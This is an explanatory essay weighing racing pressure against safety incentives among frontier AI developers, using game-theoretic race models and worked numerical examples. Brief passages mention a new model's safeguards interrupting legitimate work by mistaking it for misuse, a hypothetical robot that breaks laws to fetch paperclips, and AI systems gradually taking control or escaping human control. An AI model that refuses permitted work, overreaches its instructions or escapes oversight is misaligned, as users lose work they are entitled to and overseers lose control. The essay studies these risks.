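# Racing versus safety investment in AI development: how large are the opposing incentives?

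## The two pressures and what it means to compare them

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies compete to release stronger models. They also spend money and time making the models less likely to do harm, mainly by testing them before release, training them to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who can use them. Both kinds of work require the same engineers and computer chips, and extra testing can delay a release long enough for a rival to release first. For about a decade, economists and AI researchers have asked whether competition leads developers to take less care than the public, or even the developers themselves, would want.

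Racing pressure is whatever makes it profitable for a developer to give up some safety in order to finish sooner. A safety incentive is whatever makes it profitable for a developer to reduce the chance that its systems do harm. Few people who write on the subject deny that both exist. They disagree about which is larger, and many of their arguments contain no figure for either.

### Where the pressures come from

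Much of the racing pressure appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. US rules require the prospectus to disclose risks to investors. Some of the pressure comes from customers, who move quickly to the newest model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and that the company conceded its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Pressure also comes from the need for funding. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's revenue varies with use while many of its computing costs are fixed for years ahead, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default.

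A lead can also help a company secure scarce researchers, data and hardware before its competitors do, and make it harder for users to switch away later (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). Some developers expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI systems, and a small lead might then grow by itself. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not automate this work.

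On the other side, customers avoid products they believe are unsafe, or pay less for them. Courts can make a developer compensate the people it harms (liability), and regulators can fine it or restrict what it sells. An accident damages its reputation, and staff who care about the effects of their work may protest or leave. A large enough catastrophe would also harm the people who run the company. Askell and colleagues add that motives other than profit mostly favour caution, so an analysis that assumes pure profit-seeking describes something like the worst case. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

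Customers add to both the pressure to race and the pressure to invest in safety, because a buyer who wants a reliable model may still resent a cautious one. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, might interrupt legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. Anthropic meanwhile advertised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

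### Mechanism arguments

A mechanism argument explains how a cause pushes behaviour in one direction, but not how strongly. The comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, include two opposing examples. One is a prediction that competition will push firms to release models even when they privately expect serious harm. The other is a prediction that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the public and regulatory backlash that would follow.

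Both comments can be true of the same company at the same time. Economics has many such pairs of opposing incentives. A rise in hourly pay, for example, gives people a reason to work more, because each hour earns more, and a reason to work less, because they can earn a living in fewer hours. Whether they work more depends on which reason is stronger, and explaining either one further will not settle that. For AI developers, what matters here is the net effect of the opposing pressures on safety effort.

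Competition alone can push safety spending in either direction. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition among those firms generally raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its fees do not repay the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice but not catastrophes, so it cannot settle how competition affects the gravest risks.

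### The comparison at the margin

The pressures meet in particular decisions. Suppose that a developer has a finished model and is considering one more week of testing. Economists call this a marginal decision, because it concerns one more unit of testing and leaves aside whether to test at all. Let *V* be what the developer gains by releasing a week earlier, *p* the chance of a harmful accident that the week of testing would have removed, and *L* the private loss, meaning the part of the harm that falls on the developer itself. Skipping the week pays if

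*V* > *p* × *L*

and the developer breaks even when *p* = *V* / *L*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping a week of testing is worth $100 million to a developer. If an accident would cost the developer $5 billion, skipping the week breaks even when it raises the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. If an accident would cost it $50 billion, the break-even point is 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose the developer's engineers expect the testing to lower the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. At $5 billion, testing saves $50 million on average, which is less than the week is worth, so the developer skips it. At $50 billion, testing saves $500 million on average, so the developer tests. The arguments about customers, courts and rivals apply equally in both cases.

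*V* includes sales, easier funding and a better position against rivals. It may be small, since Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers in many markets do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. *p* covers only the accidents that this particular week would have prevented, which may be a small part of all possible accidents. *L* includes lost customers, damages, fines and the cost of having to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models", a risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus and quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If several kinds of accident are possible, the right-hand side is the sum of chance times loss for each kind.

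*V* also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers face the same choice, and the $100 million is business that a faster developer takes from a slower one. If both skip the week of testing, neither gets ahead. As before, skipping adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident, and each developer pays for its own accidents. The table shows the average result for one developer, in millions of dollars, compared with when both test. All the figures are invented.

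| Choices | Private loss of $5 billion | Private loss of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0 | 0 |
| It skips, the rival tests | +50 | −400 |
| It tests, the rival skips | −100 | −100 |
| Both skip | −50 | −500 |

With the smaller loss, a developer does better by skipping testing, whether or not its rival tests. Both therefore skip it, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice. With the larger loss, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to test. The racing pressure and the rivalry are the same in both columns, but the developers behave in opposite ways. Formal models of AI races add more players, more time and more uncertainty to this structure.

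### Sizes that are easy to confuse

Claims about how strong a pressure is often confuse its total size with its marginal size. Testing tends to find the worst problems early. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first week of testing removes 4 percentage points of accident risk and the sixth removes half a point. If an accident would lose the developer $5 billion, the first week is worth $200 million to it and the sixth $25 million. A developer that gains $100 million from each week saved will do the first and skip the sixth, even though it has a strong interest in safety overall. The same distinction applies to racing pressure. The whole AI market may be worth trillions of dollars while a single week's lead is worth very little, for instance when no rival is close.

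The loss to the developer also differs from the loss to society. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of AI systems that enable people to make sexual images of others without their consent, where the product's price leaves out the costs to victims. Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the developer would bear $50 billion of it, skipping the week breaks even for the developer when it raises the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. For society, the break-even increase is at most 0.02 percentage points, and lower if some of the $100 million merely moves from one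 company to another. If the increase falls between those two figures, the developer can expect to gain from skipping the week while society as a whole can expect to lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a similar complaint about disclosure, that the prospectus covers risks to investors at length but has little on risks to everyone else.

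Some of the harm from an accident falls on competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The developer at fault would not compensate its rivals for this harm.

When a catastrophe would be shared, the externality builds up over time, and measuring it requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, which comes to about 11 percent over a year. The total is slightly below 12 percent because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. In Gan's account, each developer gains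 from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. Gan calls the part it leaves out of its own decision the hazard externality. Delay does not necessarily lower the total hazard, because slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also lengthens exposure to the systems that already exist.

A large pressure need not have a large effect on a developer's behaviour. If skipping a week of testing would cost a developer $500 million on average, it will test whether releasing a week earlier is worth $100 million or $200 million, so doubling the racing pressure changes nothing. If skipping would cost $50 million, the decision reverses when the value of releasing a week earlier rises from $40 million to $60 million. A legal minimum testing period can also limit how much either pressure changes behaviour. Steady behaviour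 is therefore poor evidence that a developer is under little pressure, and a government could remove a strong pressure and see no difference.

Finally, developers act on the gains and losses they perceive. Askell and colleagues define payoffs relative to each company's beliefs, and they warn that an overconfident company will invest too little in reducing risk. For the developer with a private loss of $5 billion, a week of testing that removes 3 percentage points of risk is worth $150 million. If its managers believe the week would remove only 1 point, they will value it at $50 million and skip it to gain $100 million. Such mistakes are easy to make because current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, as Bengio and colleagues report. Managers can also overestimate how close a rival is, and so overvalue speed. Customers have less information than developers,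 which weakens the reward for any precaution customers cannot see. Better information could therefore change what developers do even if the actual gains and losses stayed the same.

### Three views

Many researchers hold that the incentive to race outweighs the incentive to invest in safety. A lead is worth so much, they argue, and so much of the harm falls on others, that developers will cut precautions unless something outside the market stops them. Others hold that commercial interest favours safety, because customers, courts and investors punish accidents heavily enough to make careful developers more profitable. A third view is that the answer depends on the sizes of the two incentives, which nobody has yet measured. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome of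 competition, so researchers need to establish the effects of competition in each setting.

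## The view that competition outweighs safety

Most support for this view comes from formal models of races. Modellers have to assume a size for each incentive, so the models show how large racing pressure must be for the view to hold. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Several later authors build on it.

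### A race between teams that do not know their own strength

The model has *n* teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its own safety level *s*, and otherwise ends in disaster.

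Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* can stand for the size of the commercial prize. A company with *e* = 0.5 loses half as much from a rival's success as from a disaster.

The value of *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with skimping on precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which outweighs any possible difference in capability when *μ* is 0.1 but seldom changes who wins when *μ* is 10.

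In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team then considers lowering its safety by a small amount *ε*. This raises its score by *ε* and its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, while losing to a rival with the same safety level is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *s* × *e*, so the expected gain from the cut is

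*ε* × *s* × *e* / *μ*

The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, the expected cost is

*ε* / *n*

While the gain exceeds the cost, teams keep cutting. When the cost exceeds the gain, they add safety instead. They stop adjusting when the two are equal, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions, because *s* cannot go any higher.

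With five teams and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster depends on the size of the prize, *e*. At *e* = 1 the formula gives a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60 percent. At *e* = 0.5 safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 percent. At *e* = 0.4 safety reaches 1 and the risk is zero.

In general, teams sacrifice safety only if enmity *e* is greater than *μ*/*n*. With *μ* = 2, that threshold is 0.4 for five teams and 0.2 for ten, while two teams would take complete precautions at any level of enmity up to 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win, and its precautions matter only if it wins, but a small cut in precautions still adds the same amount to its chance of winning.

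### What happens when teams learn their strength

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team now has less reason to gamble, since it will probably win anyway. Comparing gain and cost again, this time for a team with capability *x*, gives

*s*(*x*) = *x* / *K*, where *K* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1

A team with capability *K* or more takes complete precautions. The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s*(*x*) over all the capabilities the winner might have. The winner is the strongest of *n* teams, so the probability density of its capability is *n* × *x*ⁿ⁻¹ / *μ*ⁿ. Integrating from 0 to *μ* gives

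risk = 1 − *nμ* / ((*n* + 1)*K*), if *μ* is less than *K*

risk = *K*ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ), if *μ* is *K* or more

In a third version, every team knows every capability. The leading team needs only enough of an advantage to discourage the team in second place. If its lead is Δ, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to 1. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

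The table applies all three versions to the earlier example of five teams and *μ* = 2.

| Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

At *e* = 0.4, the teams are safe only while they don't know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. Frontier developers can compare their models on public tests, so the zero in the table is probably a poor guide to their behaviour.

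Adding teams no longer always raises the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 56 to 72 percent if *μ* = 1, but lowers it from about 4.7 to 4.0 percent if *μ* = 4. The effect reverses when *μ* is about 3.8.

At *μ* = 4, the winner has skimped on safety in 24 percent of five-team races and 14 percent of two-team races. But the best of five weak teams tends to be stronger than the best of two, so it skimps less. When the winner has skimped, the average risk of disaster is one in six with five teams and one in three with two. Whether a merger between two developers would make the race safer therefore depends on how much speed a developer can gain by cutting precautions.

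All three versions assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider this a strong assumption, because research also involves luck. They model two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology and vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In a perfectly decisive race between states that do not know their capabilities, their formula reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' result for two teams. When luck matters more, cutting safety improves a state's odds less, and both states choose to be safer.

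Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in their model, more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are more dangerous in most cases. They also find that a race is less risky when states know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

### When the prize is much smaller than the loss

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, argues that competitors can end up risking a catastrophe for a prize far smaller than the loss they would suffer in one. In his model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player crosses an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits all of them. The winner receives *π*, the losers receive 0, and everyone receives −1 in a catastrophe, so a *π* of 0.1 means the prize is a tenth of the size of the loss.

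Another number, *α*, determines how much strength counts in the contest. Between two otherwise equal players, a 1 percent advantage in strength raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to just under 51 percent if *α* = 3, and to about 57 percent if *α* = 30.

Polborn works through an example in which the chance of catastrophe rises steadily as players loosen their restrictions. If *N* players compete, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

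1 / (1 + [*N*² / (*N* − 1)] × (1 + *π*/*N*) / (*απ*))

With two players and *π* = 0.1, this comes to 6.7 percent at *α* = 3 and 41.7 percent at *α* = 30. A single developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway. In the riskier contest, each rival has an expected payoff of about −0.39, compared with about 0.05 if both had tight restrictions. Neither can reach the higher payoff alone, because a player that tightens its own restrictions loses ground to a rival that keeps the danger as high as before.

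Still, a player with *π* = 0.1 is not especially afraid of catastrophe, since it would accept a 9 percent chance of one in exchange for otherwise certain victory. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped if the chance of the bomb destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. If both players had Compton's limit, the formula would give a risk of roughly 1 in 44,000 even at *α* = 30. So the size of the prize matters in Polborn's model, though a very decisive contest can make up for a small prize.

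In Polborn's model, caution works only if every player is cautious. The player that values victory most determines which levels of risk can be an equilibrium, and the others loosen their restrictions to match. This may be Polborn's most useful result for the view that competition outweighs safety, because it means that one developer's sincere concern is weak evidence of how safe the race will be.

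Polborn also finds that two competitors are the worst case if the prize is no larger than the loss. With five players, the risks in the example fall to 4.5 and 32 percent. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for teams that do not know their capabilities. The results differ because the models differ in who causes the disaster. In Armstrong's model, a team's recklessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as teams join. In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than everyone else endangers itself whether or not it wins, and a small increase in strength is less likely to secure the prize when there are more players.

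### Racing at an expected loss

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion about large numbers of competitors. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to arrive first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it.

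Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "fragmentation" for the division of an industry's resources among more firms. When the industry's total money and computing power stay the same, fragmentation leads firms to devote a larger share of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also identify a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, the chance of catastrophe is so high that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose, yet firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

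Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. The winner gains 20 and the loser gains nothing unless there is a catastrophe, in which case each firm loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whichever firm wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, and the loser's is −30. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than let the other do so.

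Now suppose that the harm to each firm from a catastrophe would be 1,000. Winning is worth −286 on average and losing −300. The difference is still 14, so the tenfold increase in harm does not deter either firm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a general version of this argument, in which the harm from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and therefore cancels out when a player decides when to deploy.

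The argument holds only to the extent that a firm's choice leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If it always held, fear of catastrophe would provide no safety incentive, however large the catastrophe. In the example, suppose that a careful firm could reduce the risk from 30 to 20 percent by winning. Winning would then be worth −4 instead of −16 when a catastrophe costs 100, and −184 instead of −286 when it costs 1,000. The larger the catastrophe, the more the firm gains from being careful. Similarly, if a firm could make AGI less likely to arrive at all by dropping out, it would have a reason to do so, and that reason would be stronger the worse the catastrophe.

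In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below a critical market size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of competitors.

The model may also explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A firm may want industry-wide rules because they relieve the pressure to match its rivals. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach may even persuade rivals to slow down, which can leave all of them better off.

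### When the personal cost is small

These models treat each developer as a single decision-maker that bears the full harm of a disaster. The researcher Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), considers individuals instead. She argues that someone who wants humanity to survive may still benefit from an action that endangers it, because most of the harm falls on others.

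One of Grace's examples is a customer who can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The customer believes that systems like the AI lawyer are gradually taking control away from humanity, and cares about that. But a single purchase contributes very little to the problem, and avoiding it would cost an extra $9,900. For a customer who would pay $1 million to prevent human extinction (a figure Grace does not give), the human lawyer would be worth the extra money only if using the AI lawyer this once raised the chance of extinction by about 1 percentage point.

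Her other example is closer to the situation of a frontier developer. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built or try to call the project off. They believe that models will become a threat to humanity at some scale, and they put the chance that this model has reached it at 1 percent. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so the expected loss from deploying is less than a tenth of a career to them. Trying to call off the project would damage their career more than that, so they go ahead. If they expected objecting to end their career, it would make sense only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as that career.

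Coordination problems further weaken the personal incentive to hold back. If there is a 90 percent chance that somebody else would deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, refusing to deploy reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. Grace also expects the harm to take decades to arrive in many scenarios, and people commonly give less weight to strangers in the future than to themselves now. Many people say they do not care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake.

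Grace's argument works best where many people each add a little to the danger, as customers do. It is weaker for the head of a frontier developer, who can change the risk by much more. It is also weaker for people who expect a catastrophe within a few years, because they would be risking their own lives and their families' as well as humanity's future, and even a 1 percent chance of that might outweigh a career. Her figures are illustrations, so they show that people can knowingly take such a risk, but not how often they would.

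### The objection that the models assume their answer

Critics object that the modellers have assumed the quantities in dispute, which are how much a developer gains by being first and how much speed it gains by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be enormously powerful and that every reduction in safety improves a team's score. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in achieving AGI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' equations, teams choose complete safety if either the prize or the reward for skimping on safety is small enough.

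*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. It also advises readers not to put much weight on the numbers in its payoff tables beyond the order in which they rank the outcomes. That is reasonable, but the ranking alone does not show how much smaller the benefits of racing would have to be before caution became the better choice.

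*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates a threshold for the risk of losing control of AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If one side has stopped, the other gains by continuing only if (1 − *q*) × *W* is greater than *q* × *D*, so *q* must be below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

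Above the threshold, each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will stop, and to race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, but it requires each side to trust that the other will stop. The essay credits Grace with making the same point in earlier posts, so she can make her argument about personal costs without accepting that a race is inevitable.

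Other critics dispute the trade-off between speed and safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early when moving first is an advantage, or too late as each waits to learn from its rivals' experience. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality, and fierce competition should encourage considerable spending on safety for many types of accident.

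The same paper contains the best reply to the objection. Its author argues that frontier developers neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent rare catastrophes, while investing heavily in making their current products work well. Developers also appear to believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will largely decide humanity's future. Because developers act on the prize they expect, critics would have to show that developers expect a modest prize, not just that the real prize is modest, to refute the view.

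Developers' own statements support part of this reply. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks suggest that rivals' behaviour keeps these companies from slowing down. But the remarks fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, and executives have an interest in blaming their competitors.

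Gan goes further than most modellers by estimating how much of a race's speed comes from competition for the prize, but he also assumes the size of the prize. Experiments with human players can test whether people behave as the equilibria predict, but the experimenters choose the payoffs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers evidence about real developers, citing a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If accurate, these stories show that firms have sometimes put speed ahead of safety. Comparing the incentives would also require knowing how often developers delayed a release to finish testing, and how much risk remained after the rushed tests.

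## The view that commercial interest favours safety

Drug companies gain by reaching the market before their rivals, but they still test their products for safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries pay for much of the harm they cause. People who believe that commercial interest favours safety expect the same pressures to affect frontier AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race includes no customers who could refuse an unsafe product and no courts that could award damages.

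Developers' hurry is consistent with this view, because they may have misjudged what is profitable. As AI Impacts points out, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that speed serves their interests.

### How a market rewards care

Suppose two AI products do the same job. One has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost the buyer $1 million, and the other has a 3 percent chance. A buyer who knows this should be willing to pay up to $20,000 a year more for the safer product. If the extra safety costs the developer less than that per buyer, the developer can profit by providing it. Askell and colleagues report the general economic result that if markets work well and both companies and buyers have perfect information, companies spend the amount on product safety that is best for society.

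Failures also damage a company's reputation, which matters most if the company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Liability gives developers a reason to invest in safety even when buyers misjudge the risk. If a court would make the developer repay the buyer's $1 million loss, the riskier product costs its developer an average of $30,000 a year per buyer and the safer one $10,000, so the developer again gains $20,000 from the safer design.

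Buyers of AI seldom have the information this argument requires. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot judge the software that flies the plane. If buyers cannot tell a product with a 1 percent risk from one with a 3 percent risk, they will pay the same for both. They could wait to see which products fail, but they would suffer the failures, some of which may be irreversible. Developers also have trouble judging the risk, because they cannot test every possible input and do not fully understand how their models reach decisions.

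An unsafe product can harm many people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. An injured pedestrian can sue, but it is much harder to hold one company responsible for a gradual loss of trust in online information, and future generations cannot penalise today's companies. Microsoft has asked for regulation of facial recognition, a technology governments could use to suppress political speech. Without regulation or liability, a company that wants to build in safeguards may find that they cost more than they bring in.

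For these reasons Askell and colleagues judge that AI companies' incentives to be careful appear weaker than those in other industries. Weak incentives may still be enough if companies expect one another to be careful. Let *p* be the chance, in a developer's eyes, that its rival will take care. Taking care pays if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is the developer's payoff if both take care, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation. Developers are more likely to take care when they trust each other (high *p*), when mutual care is worth more (high *a*), when being the only careful one costs little (high *b*), when exploiting a careful rival gains little (low *c*), and when mutual carelessness is worse for everyone (low *d*).

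Customers can change the payoffs in the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to skip a week of testing. With a private loss of $5 billion, the payoffs in millions of dollars were *a* = 0, *b* = −100, *c* = 50 and *d* = −50, so both developers skipped. Suppose customers find out who tested, and a developer that skips while its rival tests loses $70 million of business, $40 million of which goes to the rival. This lowers *c* to −20 and raises *b* to −60. Testing is now the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to test. If none of the lost business went to the rival, *b* would stay at −100, and the developer would need to be more than 71 percent confident that its rival would test.

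### Reliability is part of the product

The commercial case for safety is strongest where safety and quality are the same thing. Businesses increasingly buy agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 orders a month and each mistake costs the business $100. Cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent saves the business $15,000 a month, so it has reason to pay more for the better agent. The business also has less reason to employ people to check the agent's work.

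In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason businesses keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down at once. They also credit alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer or user intends, with helping to make language models commercially viable.

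Developers respond to complaints. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay otherwise sceptical of relying on competition, describes a chief executive promising on a Sunday that some fixes to a model would arrive that day. It also predicts that when OpenAI or Anthropic finds a way to make its models more trustworthy, customers will press the other to catch up.

But an obedient agent serves whoever gives it orders. A fraudster wants reliable software as much as an honest business does, and the fraudster's victims have no say in the purchase. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information). They therefore look to defences outside the model, such as email filters, to protect against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment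 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI, which is a slow process. So businesses' caution about untested products doesn't protect against such attackers.

### A provider and its competing clients

In Tsoy's model of a supply chain, the provider's competing clients might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

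*a* + *b* / *n*^*β*

where *n* is the amount of data used to make the model safer. Here *a* is the cost that would remain even with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when *n* = 1, and *β* sets how quickly that extra cost falls. If *b* is $1 and *β* is 0.5, accidents add 10 cents to each unit with 100 training examples, 5 cents with 400 and 1 cent with 10,000. Each halving takes four times as much data.

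The provider and the clients both contribute data. The provider's data helps every client but suits each client's work less well, so Tsoy raises its quantity to a power *ρ* between 0 and 1. With *ρ* = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a client as much as 100 of its own. The provider collects its data first and then negotiates a fee with each client. The clients then decide how much data to add and, finally, how much to produce.

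Let *A* be the increase in a client's profit when its cost per unit falls by $1, and *λ* the price of one more training example. Accidents reduce the client's profit by *A* × *b* / *n*^*β*. One more example reduces that loss by about *A* × *β* × *b* / *n*^(*β*+1), and the client keeps adding examples until this saving equals *λ*. It therefore aims for

*n* = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

Competition raises *A*, because a client with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. Suppose five clients each sell a million units, and their products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If one client reduces its cost by a cent per unit, Tsoy's equations imply that its profit rises by about $11,700. Its four rivals lose about $1,700 each, so the industry gains only $5,000. The client ignores its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend on safety, so with *β* =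 1 it aims for about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

The extra spending may be worthwhile, because customers also benefit from the lower costs. In this example, the clients and their customers together gain $12,500 from the one-cent reduction, so even competing clients spend slightly less on safety than would be best for the whole market. With equally close substitutes, their spending exceeds that level too only if there are at least eight clients. Tsoy's measure of what is best for the market excludes harm to customers that no firm pays for.

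Adding competitors can also reduce safety. When there are more firms, each sells less, so a saving on each unit is worth less to it. Going from two firms to five, with the same products and *β* = 1, lowers the amount of safety data each firm aims for by about 17 percent.

In the basic model, the provider pays nothing when accidents happen. It invests in safety only because a safer model saves its clients money, which lets it charge them more. If the provider can capture half of that saving through a subscription fee, and *ρ* = 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Together, the clients would be willing to pay for more data, but they negotiate separately, and only after the provider has done the work.

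This shortfall does not always make the products less safe. Clients make up for it with their own data until they reach their target level, which costs the industry more but prevents just as many accidents. Safety suffers only if the provider should have gone beyond that level.

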